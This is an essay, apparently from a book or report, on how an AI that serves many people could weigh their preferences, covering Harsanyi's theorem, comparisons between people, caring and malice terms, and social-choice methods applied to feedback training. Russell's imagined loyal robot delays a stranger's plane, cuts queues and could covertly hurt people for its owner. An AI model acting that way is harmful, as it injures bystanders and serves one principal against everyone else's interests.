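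Russell could also change the rule for combining people's preferences and keep much of the rest. The off-switch theorem requires a machine that is uncertain about what one person wants, so it would still hold if the designer had built the machine to favor the worst off among many people, or never to kill one person to save others. That gives Russell a good reason not to make the program depend on utilitarianism. But he can't leave the rule unspecified, because a machine that affects two people with conflicting preferences will favor one of them, even if it does nothing.

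## Can one person's preferences be weighed against another's?

A robot with one free evening and two people who want its help needs some way to compare how much each would gain. Utilitarians add up the gains, but for a long time they gave little reason for doing so. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on everyone concerned, but Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that he never argued for summing in particular. Harsanyi supplied an argument for summing in 1955.

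### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking made on behalf of the group satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group ranking places it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group ranking places it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

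Harsanyi proved that any such group ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. This is surprising, because none of the premises involves addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to show where the addition comes from.

Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0 on each person's scale. An apple is worth 0.6 to Alice and a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. On the group's scale, a banana for both counts as 1 and a coconut for both as 0. We want to find x, the group's value for giving Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two lotteries that depend on the toss of a coin:

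| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Apple for Alice, strawberry for Bob | Coconut for both |
| Lottery 2 | Apple for Alice, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob |

In both lotteries, Alice has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them prefers one lottery to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good for the group.

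Lottery 1 is worth x/2. To value Lottery 2, let w be the group's value for giving Alice a banana and Bob a coconut, and let v be its value for giving Alice a coconut and Bob a banana. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Alice's preferences matter, and to her an apple is as good as a 60 percent chance of a banana. An apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Alice and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8v. Lottery 2 is worth half the sum of these two values, so x = 0.6w + 0.8v, which is a weighted sum of Alice's utility and Bob's.

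Someone who cares about equality may deny that the lotteries are equally good. In Lottery 1, Alice and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, whereas in Lottery 2 one of them always loses out. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't fix w and v. If both are 0.5, the apple and strawberry together are worth 0.7. If w is 0.9 and v is 0.1, they are worth 0.62, and a robot that used these weights would still satisfy every premise. So a designer who accepts all three premises still has to decide how much each person counts.

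Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights uses the chooser described earlier, who is equally likely to land in any of a society's n positions. She therefore gives each person's utility the same weight, 1/n. She must judge each position by its holder's tastes. But to do that she has to decide whether being Alice with an apple is better than being Bob with a strawberry, so the argument depends from the start on comparing how well off different people are.

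Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights another way. They assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. So moving Alice from a low level to a high one must add as much to the sum as moving Bob between the same levels. The argument also requires a common standard for judging whether Alice and Bob are at the same level.

Harsanyi thought we could not avoid such comparisons. He argued that a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even without objective grounds for them, and that a moral person must likewise act as if they compared people's utilities. A machine that satisfies the premises fits this description well, because it will have weights even if nobody meant to choose any.

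### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The utilities in the theorem come from people's choices among gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well anyone's life is going, which is what utilitarians wanted to add up. Suppose we can measure welfare, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A utilitarian would be indifferent between Alice and Bob each having 5 units of welfare and one having 10 while the other has 0, because the total is the same. But the sums of their utilities are about 4.5 and 3.2, so a group ranking with equal weights would place the equal outcome higher.

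Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use this example, agree with Sen but add that the theorem is still important because it connects inequality with risk. A person whose utility is the square root of her welfare would take 5 units for certain over an even chance of 10 or nothing. If people are cautious about their own welfare in this way, a group ranking that respects their choices will also favor equality between them.

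John Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, set out Sen's case formally and stressed that the sum is partly a matter of notation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern only how people rank lotteries, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. For example, if we replace each utility u with eᵘ, ranking sure outcomes for a group of two by the product of the new numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the old ones.

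Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies just as utilitarians do but refuse to call the utilities welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, who wanted a reason to think that the utilities and welfare are the same quantity.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a more careful defense. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and suppose that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, she can do this only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of that person's welfare. If utility were the square root of welfare, the Pareto principle would make her add up square roots, and she could no longer treat welfare levels of 5 and 5 as equal to 10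 and 0. So anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must also be maximizing a weighted sum of welfare.

Sen could deny that the utilitarian can extend her ranking in this way. If people are cautious about their own welfare, she has to choose between adding up welfare and respecting their choices among gambles.

Greaves thinks the whole dispute is about words. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't define what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Similarly, "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning and then proved something about it. She accepts that he established only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

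This seems right about the label, since Sen and Harsanyi could agree on which outcomes the premises favor. But someone who believes that another measure of welfare is what matters morally, such as the number of just-noticeable steps in pleasure, would have a reason to reject the premises, whatever the conclusion is called.

Russell can avoid much of this debate because his machine is meant to realize preferences, whether or not that makes people better off. But he still faces a related complaint, which Harsanyi (2008) mentions in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, that these utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Suppose Maya's 0.7 for a film, in the earlier example, reflects her dislike of risk. Her neighbor enjoys the concert, the film and the night at home as much as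 she does but doesn't mind risk, and so values the film at 0.5. A robot with one film ticket to give away would give it to Maya only because she is more cautious.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen. Andrew Critch worked out what changes if they don't in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He developed the result with Russell, whose slides credit a 2018 version to the two of them and Nishant Desai.

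Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that will plan their Sunday. It can take them to a museum, which is worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, or to the beach, which is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob. It can also split the day between the museum and the beach, which is worth 6 to each of them. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Saturday's weather will not affect how much either of them enjoys Sunday.

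If the robot gives them equal weights that never change, it will divide the day, for a total of 12. Suppose it instead promises to go to the museum if Saturday is wet and to the beach if Saturday is dry. Alice and Bob then each expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, so both prefer this promise to a certain 6.

No fixed weights would make the robot keep such a promise. If Alice had more than 60 percent of the weight, the robot would always choose the museum. If she had less than 40 percent, it would always choose the beach, and in between it would always divide the day. Critch and Russell (2017) prove the same point in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that divides a cake between two people who disagree about what color the cake will be.

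They also prove that when beliefs differ, a robot's policy is Pareto-optimal (no other policy gives someone a higher expectation without giving someone else a lower one) only if it meets two conditions. It must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed. Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If it rains, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. With these weights scaled to add up to 1, the museum scores 9, the divided day 6 and the beach 1, so the robot goes to the museum. If Saturday is dry, the ratio is 1 to 9 and the robot goes to the beach. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

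### Is it fair to reward good predictions?

The best argument for shifting the weights is that Alice and Bob would both choose this rule in advance. Critch hoped that such rules would make a shared AI system more attractive, so that rival nations might build one together instead of racing to build their own. The argument is a good one for a contract between parties who understand what they are agreeing to.

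The rule is harder to defend for a machine that serves the public, since most of the people it affects will not have agreed to it. Critch and Russell show that the robot acts as if it began with an even chance of being in one of two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and only her wishes count. In the other, Bob's beliefs are true and only his wishes count. Rain is evidence for Alice's world, so when it rains the robot gives her wishes more weight, even though being right about the weather doesn't make them more important.

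Small differences in accuracy can add up too. Suppose Alice predicts a 60 percent chance of rain each day, Bob predicts 50 percent, and it rains on 60 percent of days. Her weight would be about seven times his after 100 days and more than a thousand times his after a year. People who have had little schooling or live among false rumors would lose influence this way, although they might need help most.

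A machine could often prevent the problem by sharing a good forecast before anyone agrees to anything. Critch and Russell assume that the two people already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and suggest that later work look for ways to help people share information.

Some also question whether Alice and Bob's agreement should count at all. Philippe Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that society needn't follow a unanimous preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler take the same view in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2001), and their best-known example is a duel. Both men want to fight because each is confident that he will win, but they can't both be right.

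Alice and Bob's bet is a little like the duel. Whatever the real chance of rain, one of them will get 10 and the other 0, while dividing the day would have given them a total of 12. The bet looks good to both of them only because at least one is badly wrong about the chance of rain.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone's beliefs agree. They prove that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. If the robot gave equal weight to Alice's 90 percent and Bob's 10 percent, it would put the chance of rain at 50 percent. By that estimate, the bet would be worth only 5 to each of them, so the robot would divide the day.

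*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that doesn't require an average. An agreement counts only if everyone would accept it under some single set of beliefs. Alice would prefer the bet only if she thought the chance of rain was above 60 percent, and Bob only if he thought it was below 40 percent. Their agreement fails because no single belief about rain meets both conditions.

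Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that the duelists' agreement isn't enough to make the duel good for society, not that anyone should stop it. A robot could accept this and still let Alice and Bob bet because the Sunday is theirs to spend, which might satisfy a critic who finds it paternalistic for a robot to overrule two adults about their own day. For public decisions, their approach seems better than shifting the weights, although a well-informed machine should presumably use the best available forecast and not an average of people's guesses. Sharing beliefs may not remove the difficulty entirely. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) finds that when beliefs are imprecise, spurious agreement can arise even among people who consider the same range of probabilities possible.

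### Can we compare one person's utility with another's?

Even if everyone agrees on the facts, the sum of people's utilities depends on how we scale each person's utility. Suppose a robot has time either to tutor Alice or to repair Bob's bicycle.

| | Tutor Alice | Repair Bob's bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 6 | 2 |
| Bob's utility | 3 | 6 |
| **Sum** | **9** | **8** |
| Bob's utility, doubled | 6 | 12 |
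| **Sum with Bob's doubled** | **12** | **14** |

With the original numbers, the robot should tutor Alice, but if we double Bob's numbers, it should repair the bicycle instead. Both sets of numbers describe Bob's preferences equally well, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary.

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, we could never discover the difference. Arrow went further in 1951 and held that comparing different people's utilities has no meaning. He then proved his theorem about the limits of voting rules that use only each person's ranking of the options.

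As Harsanyi explains, utilitarians must compare *differences*, such as Alice's gain from the tutoring and Bob's gain from the repair, but they don't need to compare *levels*, meaning how well off each person is overall. Adding 100 to all of Bob's numbers would raise both sums by 100 and leave the robot's choice unchanged. Someone who wants to help whoever is worst off does need to compare levels.

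Harsanyi thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would ask which of his friends would enjoy it most. He might guess wrong, but the question would still make sense. He supposed that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person gets from a situation, based on their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew those laws, we could write a single function, V(A, R), that gives the utility of any situation A to a person with characteristics R. We have only a rough idea of V, so we make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He admitted that we might be unable to judge some cases. For example, he could not tell whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

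### Could a machine learn people's scales?

Russell lists comparing different people's preferences among the open problems for his program in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In *Human Compatible*, he gives several reasons for optimism. People have similar bodies and behave in similar ways, so their preference scales are unlikely to differ enormously. They also share some measures, such as time, that we can use to compare what they want. A machine could therefore start with a broad prior over each person's scale and narrow it by observation.

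Human bodies are similar, which is a good reason to doubt that one person is a thousand times as sensitive as another. Harsanyi made a related argument in 1955, that if two people don't differ in any way we can observe, assuming that one gets more satisfaction from the same things would violate the rules of inductive reasoning.

Narrowing the prior is harder. By Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the robot's probabilities for Bob's scale only if it is more likely under some scales than others. But a rational Bob makes the same choices whether his utilities are 3 and 6 or 3,000 and 6,000, so the robot's probabilities for his scale will not change however long it watches him choose.

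The robot cannot work out the scale of Bob's utilities from his mistakes without assuming something about how careful he is. People usually choose more reliably when more is at stake. In the common statistical model described earlier, a person picks the better option about 73 percent of the time when the utility gap is 1. If Bob does this, the gap might be 1, or it might be 10 with Bob ten times as careless, because his choices depend only on the product of his scale and his carefulness.

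Measuring preferences in time has a similar limitation. If Alice would queue for an hour to get a ticket and Bob would queue for ten minutes, the robot learns how much each values the ticket relative to their own time. It can conclude that the ticket matters more to Alice only if an hour matters about equally to both. That may be roughly true of two students, but not of a retired man and a mother with two jobs. Time is a fairer measure than money because everyone has the same number of hours in a day, but using it to compare people still assumes that those hours are worth the same to each person.

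The robot could learn more from other evidence, such as whether Bob cries, sleeps badly or has a racing heart. To infer the scale of his utilities from these signs, it has to assume that similar signs go with similar utilities in different people. We all rely on this assumption, and it is probably right most of the time. But a machine can't learn it by observing behavior, because it needs the assumption to interpret the behavior. A designer would have to build it into the prior.

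These signs may also be evidence of the wrong thing. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, distinguishes comparing how well two people's preferences are satisfied from comparing how well off they are or their mental states. Tears and heart rates are mostly evidence about feelings. But a preference in Russell's sense may concern things a person never learns about, so she may feel nothing when it isn't satisfied. Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, would see less of a problem, because he thinks welfare economics has to be about human feelings. Someone who agrees with him can compare people more easily, but would be comparing their feelings rather than their preferences in Russell's sense.

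Even with a broad prior, the robot must choose whose units to measure in. Suppose the robot's prior makes Bob's true scale equally likely to be a third of Alice's, the same as hers or three times hers. If the robot uses Alice's units, Bob's average weight is (1/3 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.44. His gain of 3 from the repair then counts as about 4.3, more than Alice's 4, so the robot repairs the bicycle. But if it uses Bob's units, the same prior gives Alice an average weight of about 1.44. Her gain then counts as about 5.8 against Bob's 3, so the robot tutors Alice.

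The robot can avoid this contradiction by measuring both people's preferences against something outside either of them, such as how much a typical person wants to avoid a day of toothache. If it has no reason to think one person is more sensitive than the other, their average weights will be equal. This is a sensible default, and it fits Russell's view that everyone should start with equal weight. But the weights are equal only when measured in days of toothache, and the robot might make different choices if its designer had used hours of queuing instead.

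### The utility monster

If people's scales could differ without limit, maximizing the sum could have appalling results. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If a meal is worth 1 to each of us and 100 to the monster, and the monster never gets full, a machine that maximizes the total will give it every meal. Derek Parfit replied that such a creature would have to be millions of times happier than anyone we know, which is hard to imagine. Russell's point about similar bodies is also a reason to think it unlikely that any human being is a utility monster.

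Harsanyi's premises alone don't imply that utility monsters are possible. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Jake Nebel observes that this implication requires a further assumption, such as that utilities have no upper limit. A designer could therefore keep Harsanyi's theorem and rule out the most extreme monsters by capping both each person's utility and the weight it receives.

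Russell remarks that humans stand to rats much as the monster would stand to us. People poison rats to protect a sack of grain, and few feel guilty about it. The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* claims more broadly that most people everywhere have always respected utility monsters, even though they find the idea repugnant. This weakens Nozick's example if we are right to treat rats as we do. But we may be favoring ourselves, and most of us would object if a creature as far above us as we are above rats decided to eat us. Russell's machine wouldn't face this choice, because he restricts it to serving human beings, based on a decision about who counts rather than a comparison of utilities.

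Among humans, fake utility monsters may cause more trouble than real ones. If a machine learned people's scales from signs of distress, anyone who wanted more of its help would have a reason to exaggerate, and people who suffer quietly would get less than they need. A designer could limit the damage by capping how far any person's scale can depart from the average, but then anyone who really does suffer much more than others would also get too little help.

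## Should every preference count, and should preferences be summed at all?

Even if a machine could measure everyone's preferences on one scale, its designer would still have to decide whose preferences it should serve, and whether it should serve all of those preferences. Russell describes two imaginary robots that he thinks would both fail. The loyal robot cares only about its owner, Harriet, and delays a stranger's plane to save her anniversary dinner. The impartial robot cares about everyone equally, so it leaves Harriet hungry and goes to help people in Somalia.

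The loyal robot would be hard to live with even if it never broke a law. Russell imagines it cutting in line at the supermarket, then walking past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream is melting. Legislators could ban each trick once they noticed it, but he expects they would be passing hundreds of new laws every day. People don't exploit most loopholes, either because they understand the moral point of the law or because they aren't clever enough to find them. A capable robot with no concern for strangers would have neither reason to hold back. If Harriet were a sadist, it would look for undetectable ways to hurt people and report back so she could enjoy their suffering.

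The impartial robot fails because nobody would buy it. Each of Russell's suggested compromises has a drawback. If how much the robot favors Harriet depends on what she paid, her dinner counts for more the richer she is, although wealth has nothing to do with how much anyone needs help. If society pays her for the robot's time, everyone's preferences can keep equal weight, but how much help reaches Somalia will depend on a public budget. Coordination stops all the robots from going to Somalia at once, but if the need is great enough, many of them will still have to go.

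Russell's objection to the impartial robot is also more about whether the robot would sell than about ethics. A government could buy a million such robots and send them wherever they would do the most good. Showing that Harriet's own robot *ought* to make her dinner would require a different argument, perhaps that its role gives it duties to her, as a nurse has duties to her own patients.

### What caring does to the sum

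Most people also care about each other, and this affects what a machine does when it adds up their preferences. In Russell's model, a person's utility is their own well-being (w) plus a *caring factor* (C) times the other person's well-being:

- Alice's utility = w_A + C_AB × w_B
- Bob's utility = w_B + C_BA × w_A
- Sum = (1 + C_BA) × w_A + (1 + C_AB) × w_B

The weight on Alice's well-being depends on how much Bob cares about her, and vice versa.

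Suppose a robot has 52 hours a month to divide between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the square root of the hours they get. Alice is selfish, with a caring factor of 0, and Bob is kind, with a factor of 0.5.

| Hours for Alice / Bob | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 / 26 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 7.65 | 12.75 |
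| 36 / 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The sum is highest when Alice gets 36 hours a month and Bob gets 16. If Bob were as selfish as Alice, each would get 26, so his kindness leaves him with ten fewer hours.

Russell expects some readers to find this grossly unfair. He replies that Bob may still be happier overall than Alice, because Bob takes pleasure in her well-being. If Bob resented the outcome, the model would need a term for resentment. In the model as it stands, Russell writes, Bob is at peace with the result and would resist any attempt to transfer resources from Alice to himself.

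That last claim doesn't follow from the model. An equal split would raise Bob's utility from 7 to 7.65, so he would welcome it. The same is true whenever Alice is selfish and both get some help. At the split that maximizes the sum of their utilities, moving a few minutes from Alice to Bob leaves the sum almost unchanged, so if Alice loses, Bob must gain. In Russell's example of a contented Bob, Alice is his newborn daughter. But even a father with a caring factor of 2 would choose to keep 10.4 of the 52 hours, whereas the robot would leave him 5.2.

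The robot is therefore giving away hours that Bob would rather keep, and he could get more of them by hiding his kindness. Russell's model also assumes that Bob cares only about Alice's well-being, not her overall utility. Russell made this assumption because caring about each other's utility is circular. If each has a well-being of 10 and adds half of the other's utility, both utilities come to 20. If each adds all of the other's utility, each utility would have to be 10 higher than the other, which is impossible.

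### Malice, envy and pride

Caring factors can also be negative. If Alice's factor for Bob is −0.5, his well-being counts for half as much as it otherwise would. If it is −1.5, the weight on his well-being is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the robot can raise the sum by hurting him. An injury that lowers Bob's well-being by 10 adds 15 to Alice's utility.

A crowd can produce the same result even if each member hates Bob much less. The weight on Bob's well-being is 1 plus everybody else's caring factors toward him, so if a thousand people each have a factor of −0.01, the weight is −9. A machine that counted such preferences might hurt members of an unpopular minority even if each person disliked them only slightly.

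Harsanyi left out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Russell cautiously agrees about malice, and thinks designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice".

A critic could object that this abandons Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Harsanyi can answer that the principle concerns what is good for Alice, while the exclusion concerns what other people owe her. She may be better off when Bob suffers, but nobody has a duty to make him suffer. This answer is consistent, but the reason for discounting a preference has to come from outside people's preferences, as in the earlier case of the misanthrope.

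Excluding hostile preferences also conflicts with the Pareto principle, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other, so that each one's utility is their own well-being minus 1.5 times the other's. If each has a well-being of 10, each has a utility of 10 − 15 = −5. If both lose everything, their utilities rise to 0. Both prefer mutual ruin, so by the Pareto principle the group ranking should place it higher too. A designer who rejects that ranking can apply the theorem only to the preferences that remain after somebody has removed the hostile ones.

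It is not always easy to decide which preferences are hostile. A murdered man's family may want his killer to suffer and believe justice requires it. Russell treats revenge as a form of malice, which a policy of deterrence and prevention could replace. Many people who believe criminals deserve punishment would disagree, so a designer who followed Russell would be taking a side in that dispute.

Russell is less willing to exclude envy and pride. He recalls a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer told Sachs he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost a wife and all his children. More ordinary examples include what the economist Fred Hirsch called *positional goods*, such as Olympic medals, which people value partly because others don't have them.

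In Russell's simplified formula, envy (E) and pride (P) both depend on the difference between two people's well-being:

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, just as malice does. If she and Bob are equally envious and proud, the effects cancel in the sum, because one gains whatever status the other loses. But if E + P is 0.5 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and neither cares about the other, her well-being gets a weight of 1.5 and his gets 0.5, so adding up utilities favors envious people, much as it disadvantages kind ones.

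Envy is hard to remove because it can look like a lack of kindness. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and envy and pride factors (E + P) that total 0.25, so her utility is 1.25w_A + 0.25w_B. Another has a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy or pride, so her utility is w_A + 0.2w_B. The first formula is exactly 1.25 times the second, so the two women would make the same choices. A robot designed to ignore envy would have to treat them differently, but it couldn't distinguish them by their choices. Russell also worries that pride may be essential to self-esteem, which a robot should presumably not disregard.

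### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have excluded more preferences than Harsanyi did. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what people get for themselves, from *external* preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their support, it counts each swimmer twice, once for the swimmer's own preference and once for the admirer's.

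Dworkin therefore objected to counting generous external preferences as well as hostile ones. On this view the robot should ignore both caring factors and give Alice and Bob 26 hours each. Bob could then give some of his hours away. With a factor of 0.5 he would keep them all, while the father with a factor of 2 would give his daughter 15.6 hours. This seems better than dividing help by Russell's sum, because Bob decides how generous to be.

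One difficulty with Dworkin's rule is that personal and external preferences are often tied together, as he admitted. Someone who wants to live in a quiet religious town, for instance, has a preference about both her own life and her neighbors'. Another difficulty is that the rule would leave out many moral convictions, such as a wish that nobody should go hungry. Russell thinks it an advantage of his approach that it can include them. If some people would accept a lower total to avoid severe inequality, their machine can take that into account without assuming that they are right. Dworkin could reply that people who oppose torture are making a claim about what is right, and don't want a machine to weigh that claim as one more taste.

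### The separateness of persons

John Rawls objected to summing preferences across people, whether or not some are excluded first. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" because it applies this reasoning to society as a whole, where one person may suffer the harm and somebody else get the benefit.

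T. M. Scanlon later gave the example of Jones, a technician who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If Jones's pain counts as 1,000 and each viewer's annoyance as 0.01, then with more than 100,000 viewers the sum favors leaving him there. Scanlon thinks we should instead compare people's complaints one at a time, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

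Many people share Scanlon's judgment about Jones, but we sometimes let small benefits to many people outweigh grave harm to a few. A higher speed limit saves millions of drivers a few minutes and kills some of them. Scanlon's supporters can answer that each driver accepts a tiny risk for a benefit of their own, whereas Jones is already suffering for other people's benefit. They also need to explain why a rescuer should save five people rather than one when each of the six has an equally strong claim to be saved, which a utilitarian can explain by counting the people saved.

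Rawls's own alternative, like Harsanyi's argument, imagines people choosing a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Rawls's choosers also don't know the probability of ending up in each position, so they guard against the worst one. Given the earlier choice between utilities of 3, 6 and 12 and utilities of 6, 6 and 6, someone who reasoned this way would pick the equal society, while Harsanyi's chooser would pick the one with the higher average. Harsanyi replied that anyone who always planned for the worst case would never cross a street. But Rawls meant his argument to apply to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as liberty and income, so it gives little direct guidance to a robot deciding how to use one free evening.

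### Principles and agreements instead of sums

Several writers on AI have taken up Rawls's concern with principles that people can accept despite their disagreements. Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that theorists need to find fair principles for AI that people would endorse on reflection despite widely differing moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. He later argued that some AI systems must also satisfy egalitarian norms of justice, which require that operators be able to justify the systems publicly and that the systems support citizens' rights and take particular account of the worst-off.

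In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think it is not enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives adequate guidance when several parties are involved or takes seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

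Harriet has a claim on her robot's time because she bought it, the secretary-general has a claim not to have her plane sabotaged, and people in Somalia may have a claim to some help. A robot that summed preferences would consider only how much each of them stands to gain or lose. Under a set of principles, it might have to leave the plane alone however much Harriet wanted her dinner, and still be free to cook for her. But somebody must choose the principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points to public deliberation through a process that people regard as fair, while acknowledging that more participatory processes still need to be developed.

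*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what such agreements could cover. It proposes that each AI system follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would promote its user's interests without harming anyone else.

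Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that could write out copyrighted stories. Most users say they would enjoy this, so adding up their answers would favor it. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would prefer such a policy once they understood its effects. When judging whether content is harmful, a developer might give more weight to the people most at risk, who also tend to know more about the harm.

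They also object on practical grounds to building one machine that maximizes everyone's preferences. It would have to solve the problems of a central planner, and no company or government that could build it has an incentive to make it impartial. They fear that it would end up imposing its creators' values. These are good reasons not to build such a machine, but a utilitarian could accept them, since a plan that ends in tyranny won't satisfy many preferences.

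People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. In other cases, designers could use norms that people *would* agree to. Predicting an agreement takes less work than negotiating one, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever makes the prediction. The terms also depend on the parties' starting positions. If a poor farmer bargaining with a rich company would end up with a bad deal, a machine that predicts this correctly will give him that deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore ask for a fair starting position, or for reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, but people will disagree about what counts as either.

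### What voting theory adds

Voting is the most familiar way to make a decision when people disagree. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has a serious drawback. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a method that

- works whatever rankings people submit,
- gives a complete and transitive group ranking,
- puts A above B if everybody does, and
- decides between A and B using only how people rank those two.

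The only method that does all of this is a dictatorship, in which the group always shares one person's strict preferences. Harsanyi's sum avoids the problem by using the strength of people's preferences, but it then needs a way to compare that strength between people.

Russell was one of twelve authors who brought this field, called social choice theory, to bear on language models. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that to avoid dictators and vetoes, designers generally have to give up Arrow's last condition. Many voting methods then become available, and they can disagree. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

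| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known methods pick three different winners:

| Method | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | C gets 25, B gets 24, A gets 20 | C |
| Instant runoff (eliminate the option with fewest first places) | C goes out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
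| Ranked pairs (drop the narrowest majority in a cycle) | A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, C beats A 15–8; drop the first | B |

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already use something like one of these methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that, under ideal conditions, the usual way of learning a reward ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. In the example, this would favor C, which the fewest people put first. A Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable, which can be good, but critics complain that such answers are often bland.

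Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result of a Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler voting rule. If 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if its two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters may split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins. Chatbots produce many slightly different versions of the same answer, so the same problem could easily arise in training.

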